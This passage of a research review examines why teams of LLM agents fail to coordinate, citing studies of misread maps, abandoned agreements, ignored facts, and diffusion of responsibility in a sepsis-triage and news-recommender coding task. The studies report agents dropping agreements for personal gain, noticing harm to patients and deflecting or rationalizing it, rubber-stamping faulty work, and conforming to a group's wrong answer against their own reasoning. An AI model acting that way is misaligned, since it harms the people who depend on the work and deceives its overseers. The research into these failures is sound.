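The clearest case of false common ground comes from a task in which two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to find a route across a seven-by-seven grid of streets. Both could see one-way streets, but only Agent 2 could see walls. Agent 2 wrote a "combined map" before Agent 1 had contributed anything that could be placed on it. Agent 2 swapped rows and columns, so a wall at (3,1) was recorded at (1,3), and six of the eight walls ended up in the wrong place. The other two were on the diagonal, where swapping makes no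 difference. Agent 1 corrected some coordinates but didn't question the walls, and the agents planned their route around the walls on Agent 2's map.

Sun and colleagues treat this as an agent inventing facts, although it began when Agent 2 misread its own map. Conversation made the error harder to catch. Agent 1's view showed no walls, so its acceptance of the list was no evidence that the list was right. Agent 1 could still have asked Agent 2 to read out a row of the map.

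Sun and colleagues also added an instruction for each stage. Agents had to cite a source for every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recheck a proposal before accepting it. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the average score rose by 0.079 in the main results but only by 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in an appendix comparing 31 of the tasks.

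Integration, or writing out the combined information, had been the best single predictor of the tax, but leaving out the instruction to do it made little difference. The other three instructions still recovered 36% of the tax. Without the instruction to recheck, the recovered share fell to 10%. Integration may be more a sign that a conversation is going well than a cause of it, though the margins of error overlap.

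### Agreements that agents make and then break

Agents may reach an agreement and then not act on it. Yao and colleagues had two agents buy resources from a common supply for their own private projects. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both bought at the same time. If they ordered more of a resource than was available, both earned nothing. The 720 games used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

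Each agent in this setting earns its own reward and their interests often conflict, so the setting is not fully cooperative. The most relevant games for agent teams are those in which both agents could earn their individual maximum at once. Even in these games, pairs that could talk found the best joint result in only about 70% of rounds, compared with about 40% for pairs that couldn't.

Orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. A language model labelled 41.7% of these rounds as cases where an agent had abandoned an agreement. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private notes without referring to its proposal. In others, it switched to a purchase that would earn it more. Yao and colleagues see both as failures to treat an agreement as a constraint on action. The second could also be self-interest, which would not explain failures in a team with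 a common goal.

In one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini received full information about each other's projects, which helped to distinguish missing knowledge from broken agreements. The share of rounds in which the judge saw mismatched understanding fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. But the rate of abandoned agreements hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, and the pairs found the best joint result no more often. The agents still described their projects in 61% of rounds, although both already had the descriptions. They may not have treated this information as common ground, or they may describe projects by habit.

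Agents changed their purchases more often after obvious failures than after hidden ones. They repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time after ordering too much, but 29% of the time when their purchases were merely worse than they could have been. The new purchases weren't necessarily good. Yao and colleagues note that 83.3% of rounds after an excessive order earned something, but about the same share of all rounds stayed within the supply.

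### Knowing what a partner knows, and acting on it

Building common ground requires partner modelling, because an agent has to judge what its partner already knows before deciding what to say. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe and want "theory of mind". *DialToM (2026)*, a dialogue benchmark, adopts a distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting another agent's behaviour) and functional theory of mind (choosing one's own actions based on that prediction).

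An agent may have the literal kind without the functional kind. *EnactToM (2026)* tested both in simulated physical environments where agents must coordinate. On the hard tasks, seven leading models answered an average of 45% of questions about others' beliefs correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. These results exaggerate the gap because the first is an average, while the second counts only tasks completed every time. The results for two of the models allow a fairer comparison.

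| Model | Belief questions, average | Tasks, average | Belief questions, right all three times | Tasks, completed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 63.3% | 6.7% | 37.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

The gap is still large, but an agent could fail a task even if it uses its beliefs about a partner correctly, because the task also requires planning and carrying out several actions.

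Evidence is mixed on how well models track what others know. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees? (2026)* reports that most leading models did little better than chance at tracking what characters know and predicting what they will do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation (2026)* reports more positive results on tasks where agents had to produce particular beliefs in characters by sending them to different rooms to control what they saw. The newest models managed many of these tasks, and did better when the intended belief was true than when it was false.

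Telling an agent to think about its partner doesn't necessarily help. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) paired a robot with a simulated human on 1,000 household tasks, with a language model controlling each agent. The two could not message each other. Letting each see what the other was doing when they were in the same room reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. But requiring them to predict each other's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

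The predictions may have done harm because they were often wrong. Even with complete information about the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time. The prompt for predictions also described the partner's tools, and this extra text may have distracted the models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people seldom reason explicitly about each other's minds in everyday interaction, so forcing agents to do so may not imitate human teamwork well.

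The same experiment shows why it matters where information came from. In one condition, agents in the same room automatically shared what they knew about objects, but the software didn't mark which facts came from the partner. A cup could appear in a new place in an agent's records with no sign of who had moved it. The weakest model performed worst when objects' locations were shared but the partner's activity wasn't shown.

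Writing down their beliefs seemed to help agents in an earlier experiment, though probably more by improving their memory than by improving their models of their partners. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) tested teams of three GPT-4 agents that had to find and defuse bombs. When each agent kept a written summary of its beliefs, the average time fell from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. These summaries were mainly about rooms and bombs, and the agents otherwise remembered only the last two rounds. The averages come from three trials per condition.

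### Facts left unsaid and facts left unused

Studies disagree about what mainly goes wrong. HiddenBench's forced-disclosure result suggests that agents fail to share facts, but in CooperBench's expectation failures, agents fail to use the facts they receive, disregarding their partners' plans.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate the two faults using tasks simple enough to calculate the best possible answer from any set of facts. They also identify a third problem, accurate messages that leave out what matters. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both will correctly say 50%, and the team learns nothing. The team could tell whether they match if each agent reported the connector type it knows.

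In a lookup task, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 error codes, each with a yes-or-no decision, and a second agent knew which code had come up. With only 64 tokens for messages, the pair got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and in all 100 when the second agent could state the code first. When the first agent knew the code from the start, both methods were right every time. Stating the code therefore helped only by telling the first agent what its partner needed. The benefit also depended on the second agent using its chance to state the code. A small Gemma model left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from having that chance.

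Chu and Shen also produced the opposite fault. They compressed a whole table of 1,024 entries into one message. The receiving agent had all the information it needed but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With more room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly.

Debates between agents provide further evidence of unused information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and found failures to recover from or correct errors in 94.9% of them. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it, so the paper's comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents had settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones.

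Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement.

| Task | Could the sender tell which facts mattered? | What did the receiver have to do? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Not easily, because a fact's importance depended on facts that others had | Combine a few short facts | Unvoiced facts, at least for GPT-4.1 |
| Lookup, small table | Not until its partner named the code | Read one entry | Unvoiced facts |
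| Lookup, large table | It didn't need to, because it sent everything | Find one entry in a long, compressed table | Unused facts |
| CooperBench | Partly, because the agents knew that their edits might overlap | Fit its code to a plan it couldn't check | Unused facts, in the largest group of failures |
| Debates | Usually, because the agents were answering the same question | Give up an answer it had already stated | Unused facts |

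Agents seem most likely to omit facts when they can't judge what their partners need, and short message limits make this worse. They seem most likely to fail to use facts they receive when the message requires a lot of further work or conflicts with something they have already decided. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment has varied all these conditions within one task.

People who read traces can easily spot a message that an agent ignored, but they are likely to miss a fact that no agent mentioned, because no message records it. Annotated logs therefore tend to overstate how often agents ignore facts they were told, relative to how often they fail to share facts. Forcing agents to disclose what they know measures the effect of unshared facts directly.

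A team can also have both faults. If agents state the decisive fact 50% of the time and use it 90% of the time once they have it, they succeed in 45% of cases. Making them always state the fact would raise the success rate to 90%, while making them always use it would raise the rate only to 50%. If the two rates were reversed, the gains from these repairs would be swapped, so a repair that helps one team only slightly may work well in another.

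The street map fits neither description, because Agent 2 stated where the walls were and both agents used that information. The failure arose because the positions were wrong and only Agent 2 could check them. Sun and colleagues' instruction to cite a source for every claim targets such cases, but Agent 2 could have truthfully cited its own map and still misread it.

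## Responsibility for checking

In the street-map task, only one agent could check where the walls were. In most teams, several agents can test the finished work, but sometimes none of them does. Suppose the web shop's database agent and payments agent each write half of the code for a refund feature, and the finished program sends some refunds to the wrong customer. At least four situations could lead to this.

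| Situation | What happens in the web shop | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The payments agent assumes that the coordinator has tested a complete refund, but it hasn't | Telling the payments agent that nobody has run the test |
| Narrow task | The payments agent knows that nobody has tested a complete refund, but its task covers only its own code | Making the test part of an agent's task |
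| Passing on | The payments agent sees a refund go astray and reports it to the coordinator, which does nothing | Settling which agent has to fix such faults |
| Superficial check | The database agent has the job of testing refunds but runs only some old tests | Specifying what the test must cover |

Only a mistaken belief is strictly an error about what another agent has done. In the other cases, the agent may have an accurate picture of its team. Reporting a fault may even be right if the agent that receives the report is the one that can fix it.

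The log often looks much the same in all four cases. The agents report that they have finished, but the fault is still there. As with the phone login, one added line could distinguish between two of the explanations, in this case a mistaken belief and a narrow task. After reading that nobody has run a complete refund yet, an agent that had relied on someone else's test would probably run one, while an agent that regards the test as outside its task would probably carry on as before.

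### Bystanders and blame

Diffusion of responsibility means that a group member is less ready to act on a problem when others could act too. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this effect on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker seemed to have a serious seizure. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

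Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

Darley and Latané give three possible reasons why students in larger groups were less likely to help: the duty to help is shared, any blame for not helping is shared, and somebody else may already be helping. Only the third is a belief about what others have done, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the other two. The students' own accounts don't settle the question either, because those in the larger groups said that the other listeners had made no difference to them.

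Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use the term "diffusion of responsibility" differently. In their definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the US President vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

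They prove that a procedure can avoid such cases only if, however events unfold, one agent can eventually decide the outcome alone. They call this an "elected dictatorship". With only two agents, one must have this power from the start. The proof assumes that agents act in turn and that each knows what the earlier ones did.

Under this definition, a coder that submits faulty code and a reviewer that approves it are both responsible, however carefully they worked. The definition doesn't cover whether having a reviewer made the coder less careful, which is what Darley and Latané's experiment is about. It also assumes that every agent knows what came before, so no agent can wrongly believe that somebody has run a test. The theorem therefore helps decide whom to hold to account, but it doesn't predict how often a team will miss a fault.

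### How much extra checkers add

One checker that catches 90% of faults misses 10%. Suppose a team has three checkers instead, and each checks less carefully because the others are also checking, so that each catches only 50%. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³), which is slightly worse than with one careful checker. To match that checker, each of the three would have to catch about 54%.

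Darley and Latané did the same kind of calculation for their victim. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. By the end of the seizure, they estimated this chance at 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra listeners almost exactly made up for each listener's lower readiness to help. But after 45 seconds, a single listener had helped about half the time, while the estimate for five listeners was still zero.

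Both calculations assume that the checkers miss faults independently, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. If three copies catch exactly the same faults, the second and third add nothing, and the team misses 50% of the faults.

Most cases fall in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two checkers' misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If each checker catches half of the faults, two checkers disagree about a fault with probability 0.5 × (1 − ρ). Whenever the three are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance of a split verdict is 0.75 × (1 − ρ). If the unanimous verdicts are misses as often as catches, then

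- share of faults that all three miss = 12.5% + 37.5% × ρ

Several studies have measured such correlations for language models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify how the sentences in a pair relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports separate figures for judges from the same model family and from different families. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked each of seven small models the same question ten times. The table shows the formula applied to these results.

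| Three checkers that each catch half of the faults | Correlation | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12.5% |
| Different model families (SynthAVE) | 0.34 | 25% |
| Same model family (SynthAVE) | 0.53 | 32% |
| Repeated answers from one model (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50–0.93 | 31–47% |
| Identical | 1 | 50% |

The effective number of checkers, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), is a common way to express the loss. For Kohli's panel, it is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

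Using different models helps, but they can still share errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of up to 30 small models debate their answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of one model ended up with no more variety in their answers than a single agent. Of the changes they tested, only mixing models raised this limit on variety. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

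These correlations come from judging text, so they may not carry over to testing software. Agents in a team have different contexts, which should make their errors less alike. But a test gives the same result whichever agent runs it, so the team needs only one agent to decide to run it. If eight copies with similar instructions all consider the test outside their tasks, the team is no safer than a single agent that makes the same judgment.

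### One manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. A manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a set of files and could run any part of the program, but they could not message each other.

The two programming tasks came from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the sepsis task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

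No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it could catch at most half of the cases. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

In the recommender task, the program picked 50 news articles from a set of 90, 45 of which were false. The goals were for at most 5% of the picks to be false and for the picks to have at least five million views in total. Neither goal could be met, because any list of 50 had to include at least five false articles, or 10%, and the 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. The safety score is the share of picks that were not false.

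Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The table shows how many points the teams' average safety score was below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from how a team using that model did on a different task.

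A lower safety score usually came with a better score on the business goal, so a team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice between these goals as the standard because that agent could see the whole problem. The teams' results could be seen as a different choice between the two stated goals, but it is hard to call them a choice if no agent ran the finished program to see which patients it would discharge.

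### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out whether diffusion of responsibility explained the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had

- tested the complete program on real data,
- discovered that it was harming patients, for example by missing most sepsis cases, and
- tried to fix this.

These steps resemble Latané and Darley's model of human bystanders. In that model, according to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and accept responsibility for acting.

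The annotating model also labeled how agents avoided fixing harm they had seen. An agent "deflected" if it wrote that another agent should fix the problem, and "rationalized" if it argued that the problem needed no fixing. Others noticed the harm and simply approved the work. Every label required a quotation from the transcript. But the annotating model had each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't report comparing those labels with human readers' labels.

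On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap between teams and single agents is associated with these differences. It measures the gap across all models, then measures it again while holding constant whether any agent tested, found harm and fixed it. If the three behaviours account for the gap, the second measurement should show little gap.

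| Held constant | Single agent's advantage on sepsis (points) |
|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 |
| Model and testing | 18.4 |
| Model, testing and discovering | 16.8 |
| Model and all three behaviours | 3.9 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, (24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1. The gap shrinks most when fixing is added to the analysis. Testing still matters, because an agent can only fix harm it has found.

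A fix is associated with a safety score about 36 points higher, while discovering harm is associated with a score about 18 points lower. The lower score is probably because bad programs contain more harm for agents to discover, rather than because discovery makes a program worse.

Since the researchers assigned the arrangements at random, the gap is an effect of working in a team. The 84% is less certain because nobody assigned agents to test or not to test, and teams that tested may have written better code for some other reason. The figure also varies by model. The three behaviours account for 79% of the gap for Mythos Preview, 56% for Opus 4.7 and all of it for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 had little gap to explain.

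On the recommender task, the same analysis reduces the single agent's advantage only from 12.4 points to 10.4. This 16% reduction is not statistically significant, and the estimate is fairly precise, so more runs would probably not change it much. Agents discovered harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and in none of the Mythos Preview runs. Most of the gap on the recommender task must have another cause.

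Shen and colleagues' earlier study suggests that the difference arises in the program's design, before there is anything to test. With Opus 4.1, single agents mostly combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capitals, while teams mostly relied on the model alone. Requirements that the manager left out of a coder's assignment tended to disappear.

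In one of these runs, one agent wrote documentation saying that the team's system would minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. The final list was 88% false, compared with 20% for a single agent. The code would make sense in a tool that lists suspicious articles for inspection, so its writer may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, the two agents understood the task differently, but checking the finished list could have revealed the problem.

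### Why a safety lead did better than reviewers

Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. No combination reliably closed the gap.

In Shen and colleagues' transcripts, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run involving a recommender system, an agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm. Such checks are superficial, and the approval may also make the agent that wrote the work less careful. The order of work may matter too, because a reviewer may have to approve one module before the others exist, when there is no complete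 program to run.

Other changes did better. In one, the manager appoints a designated safety lead, a coder who is responsible for the safety of the complete program and may change any file. In another, the manager writes a specification called a safety document before dividing the work and shares it with every coder. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, and how much of the sepsis gain the three behaviours account for.

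| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | Share from testing, discovering and fixing | Recommender gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested the sepsis program and fixed its faults much as a single agent would. The document hardly changed how often teams tested. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why using both worked best. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, as expected if missed checks caused little of that gap. Using both closed about two-thirds of it.

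In another arrangement, closer to a direct test of diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whichever module it came from. This gave each coder much the same duty and authority as a safety lead, but it did not reliably close the gap. One responsible agent did better than eight, as Darley and Latané's results would suggest.

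The comparison is flawed because the manager assigned safety to the lead as a job, whereas the eight coders had a general instruction on top of their modules. Assigning the complete test as a job to two or more coders would show whether the number of responsible agents matters or only the form of the instruction.

The lead also helped outside programming. In ten consulting tasks, some of them ethically dubious, teams wrote business proposals and a language model graded their ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's, and adding a document as well raised them further. Opus 4.7 teams also showed some gaps relative to a single agent, and the other models' gaps were smaller.

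### Mistaken belief or a narrow task

Srinivasan and colleagues have no label for the belief that another agent has already tested the program. The label "deflecting" comes closest, but it concerns who should fix a fault rather than who has looked for one. The study therefore can't show how often agents were wrong about each other.

Its results mostly fit the narrow-task explanation. Some agents saw that the program was failing patients and still did nothing, so they can't have assumed that it had passed a test. Ignorance of the safety goal doesn't explain the lack of testing either, because testing hardly increased when every coder was given a safety document stating that goal. A lead helped by making the complete program part of one agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its task can also do damage.

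Mistaken beliefs may still have contributed, particularly for Mythos Preview. Coders in the ordinary team couldn't ask whether anyone had run the program, much as Darley and Latané's students couldn't ask whether anyone had gone for help. A group chat raised the Mythos Preview teams' sepsis score by 54 points, nearly the whole gap, although nobody had made any agent responsible for safety. The chat could have corrected false assumptions about testing, but the agents could also have used it to decide who would test. It didn't improve the score for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 teams.

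Asking the agents may not settle the matter. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that what agents said about responsibility in joint decisions had little to do with how they behaved. The one-line test from the web shop avoids this problem because it measures what an agent does after learning that nobody has checked.

### Other models

Nobody seems to have repeated the nine-agent experiment outside the Claude family, a limitation that Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier study by Shen and colleagues found similar gaps with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but it isn't an independent replication, because all four researchers on the nine-agent experiment also worked on it.

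Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, and neither showed a general gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in a team, which left little room for teams to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted e-mails, so their teams barely functioned. When the OpenAI models were graded against OpenAI's own published rules, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios. These null results are weak evidence that the problem is specific to Claude, but they don't support the idea that it is universal.

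Results for Claude models also vary between versions. Shen and colleagues found a gap for Opus 4.1 that nearly vanished with Opus 4.5 on the sepsis and consulting tasks but stayed the same size on the recommender task. Srinivasan and colleagues later found a 35-point gap on the sepsis task for the newer Opus 4.6. Team structure may account for some of the change, because the two studies organized their teams differently and coders in the earlier study had to get each other's approval.

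Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested more recent models from three developers. They told each model that a group of simulated colleagues had reached a particular conclusion, which was always wrong. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% when two colleagues agreed on a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepted wrong answers from its colleagues, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

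Despite the paper's title, the behavior is closer to conformity than to diffusion of responsibility. In some runs the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but reported the group's answer, so it had done the check and discarded the result. Darley and Latané's students couldn't hear how the other listeners reacted, so they had no group answer to follow.

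## How many recorded failures the concepts cover

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to provoke one kind of error each, so the results can't show what share of failures in ordinary work each concept explains. Estimating that share requires a large set of traces in which someone has recorded every failure, including those unrelated to teamwork.

### From traces to a list of failures

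A failure taxonomy lists and defines the ways a system fails, called failure modes. Cemri and colleagues built MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) with grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours studying the first 150 traces, which came from five systems. They noted the failures they saw, compared them across traces, merged similar ones and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure.

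Three annotators then tested whether the definitions were clear. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. That is high, but they had spent about ten hours settling their differences, so readers new to the definitions might agree less. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy.

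Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them, using the definitions and some examples that experts had labelled. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the labels that experts had assigned, and 83% of the labels it assigned were correct. These figures are averages over all failure modes, so the error rate could be much higher for a rare mode. Pitre and colleagues found that models were unreliable at assigning detailed labels directly from whole debates, although they used a different list of failures.

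The traces come from seven systems working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The percentages below are from the October 2025 version of the paper, which gives about 32% for failures between agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an older figure of 36.94%, from an analysis of just over 200 traces.

### Fourteen modes and four concepts

The table matches each MAST mode to the closest concept from research on human teams. One trace can have several labels, but the percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all the labels rather than of the traces.

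| Mode | Share of labels | Closest concept | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Task specification disobeyed | 11.8% | None | – |
| 1.2 Role disobeyed | 1.5% | Shared mental model (who does what) | Generous |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | None | – |
| 1.4 Lost conversation history | 2.8% | None | – |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Shared mental model (when the work is done) | Generous |
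| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | None | – |
| 2.2 No clarification sought | 6.8% | Transactive memory or common ground | Strict |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | None | – |
| 2.4 Information withheld | 0.85% | Common ground or transactive memory | Strict |
| 2.5 Another agent's input ignored | 1.9% | Common ground or shared mental model | Strict |
| 2.6 Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | None | – |
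| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | Shared mental model or common ground | Generous |
| 3.2 Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Diffusion of responsibility | Generous |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | None | – |

The strict reading includes only failure modes in which information fails to pass between agents or has no effect when it arrives. These account for about 10% of the labels. The generous reading adds modes that a wrong belief about a teammate could easily produce, such as ending the work because another agent seems to have finished it. That brings the total to about 38%. An agent working alone could show the remaining modes for the same reasons.

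Some of the judgements in this mapping are open to dispute. Step repetition, the most common failure mode, need not involve a mistake about another agent. In Cemri and colleagues' example, HyperAgent's Planner and Navigator each write a paragraph of their own twice. But an agent might also repeat a step because it doesn't know that another agent has already done it.

Incorrect verification also falls outside the generous reading, because an agent did check the work, but got it wrong, so the job was not left undone. Missing verification fits diffusion of responsibility better, but only loosely. In one AG2 run, the team added up a shopping bill using the number of fish, 20, as the price of the fish in dollars. No agent checked the total, but an agent working alone might not have checked it either.

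Mode 1.5 is the most doubtful inclusion, and it accounts for nearly half of what the generous reading adds. In the published example, one agent explains three times that a mathematics problem lacks the information needed to solve it, and the other replies each time with the same stock request to continue. A fixed message hardly reflects a mistaken belief about when the work is done. Without this mode, the generous figure falls to about 25%.

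The most doubtful exclusion is mode 2.6, the mismatch between reasoning and action. Its published example is the pylint run, in which the Navigator found the cause of a bug and drafted a fix but told the Planner neither. This is clearly an unshared fact. HyperAgent's Navigator does much the same in two other published examples, both about the plotting program matplotlib. Annotators labelled one as withheld information and the other as repetition, a conversation reset and a disobeyed role. The same behaviour therefore appears under several labels, depending on what else the annotators noticed. Counting every mode 2.6 failure as an error about a teammate would raise the generous figure to 51%.

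Even the strict modes include cases that aren't failures of shared understanding. The agent that agreed the painter needed 49 hours and then answered 14 is labeled as ignoring input, although it wasn't wrong about what anyone knew. The 10% and 38% are therefore reasonable estimates, not a minimum and a maximum.

By the strict reading, only 30% of the labels for failures between agents (modes 2.1 to 2.6) are for agents misjudging what information others need, which is the cause Cemri and colleagues give for the whole category. Most of the others are for a restarted conversation, a derailed task or an agent that didn't follow its own reasoning.

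### Shares of labels and shares of runs

A kind of failure that accounts for a small share of the labels can still occur in many runs. Cemri and colleagues give counts for 400 of the traces, from two systems running on two open-weight models. The table applies the two readings to those counts.

| Model and system | Labels per trace | Strict share | Generous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev | 2.9 | 1% | 40% |
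| Qwen2.5-Coder, MetaGPT | 2.1 | 8% | 55% |
| CodeLlama, ChatDev | 8.0 | 7% | 37% |
| CodeLlama, MetaGPT | 5.8 | 9% | 39% |
| All 400 traces | 4.7 | 7% | 40% |

The totals are close to those for the whole dataset, but the generous share comes from different failures in the two systems. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the share in ChatDev comes mostly from agents that don't know when to stop, while in MetaGPT it comes mostly from early endings and missing checks.

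The strict modes make up 7% of these labels but appear in between 24% and 34% of the traces, depending on how often two of them occur in the same trace. Most of these traces come from CodeLlama, a weak model whose runs usually had several other failures. In a run with eight labels, it is hard to tell which failure, if any, was decisive.

Cemri and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Their percentages imply 38 failed runs and 22 successful ones. They describe withheld information as almost exclusive to failed runs, but this rests on only two failures. Agents failed to seek clarification in two failed runs and two successful ones. They did not know when to stop in four failed runs and no successful ones. The comparison helps a little, but there are too few runs to establish which failure modes matter most.

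*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST's labels to agents running newer models. Incorrect verification was the mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. None of the four concepts covers this mode well. The paper's overall rates for the other modes are nearly identical to MAST's, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

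### Recasting failures as questions about a teammate

A more direct way to find errors about teammates is to look for a specific teammate and a specific mistake in each trace. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried this with MAST's traces. They wanted to turn failures between agents into test questions about what another agent knew or intended, and what the acting agent should therefore have done. A trace qualified only if it met four conditions:

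- One agent has an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge.
- Another agent acts without taking proper account of it.
- The trace contains enough evidence to identify a better action.
- The case allows a reasonably clear question and answer.

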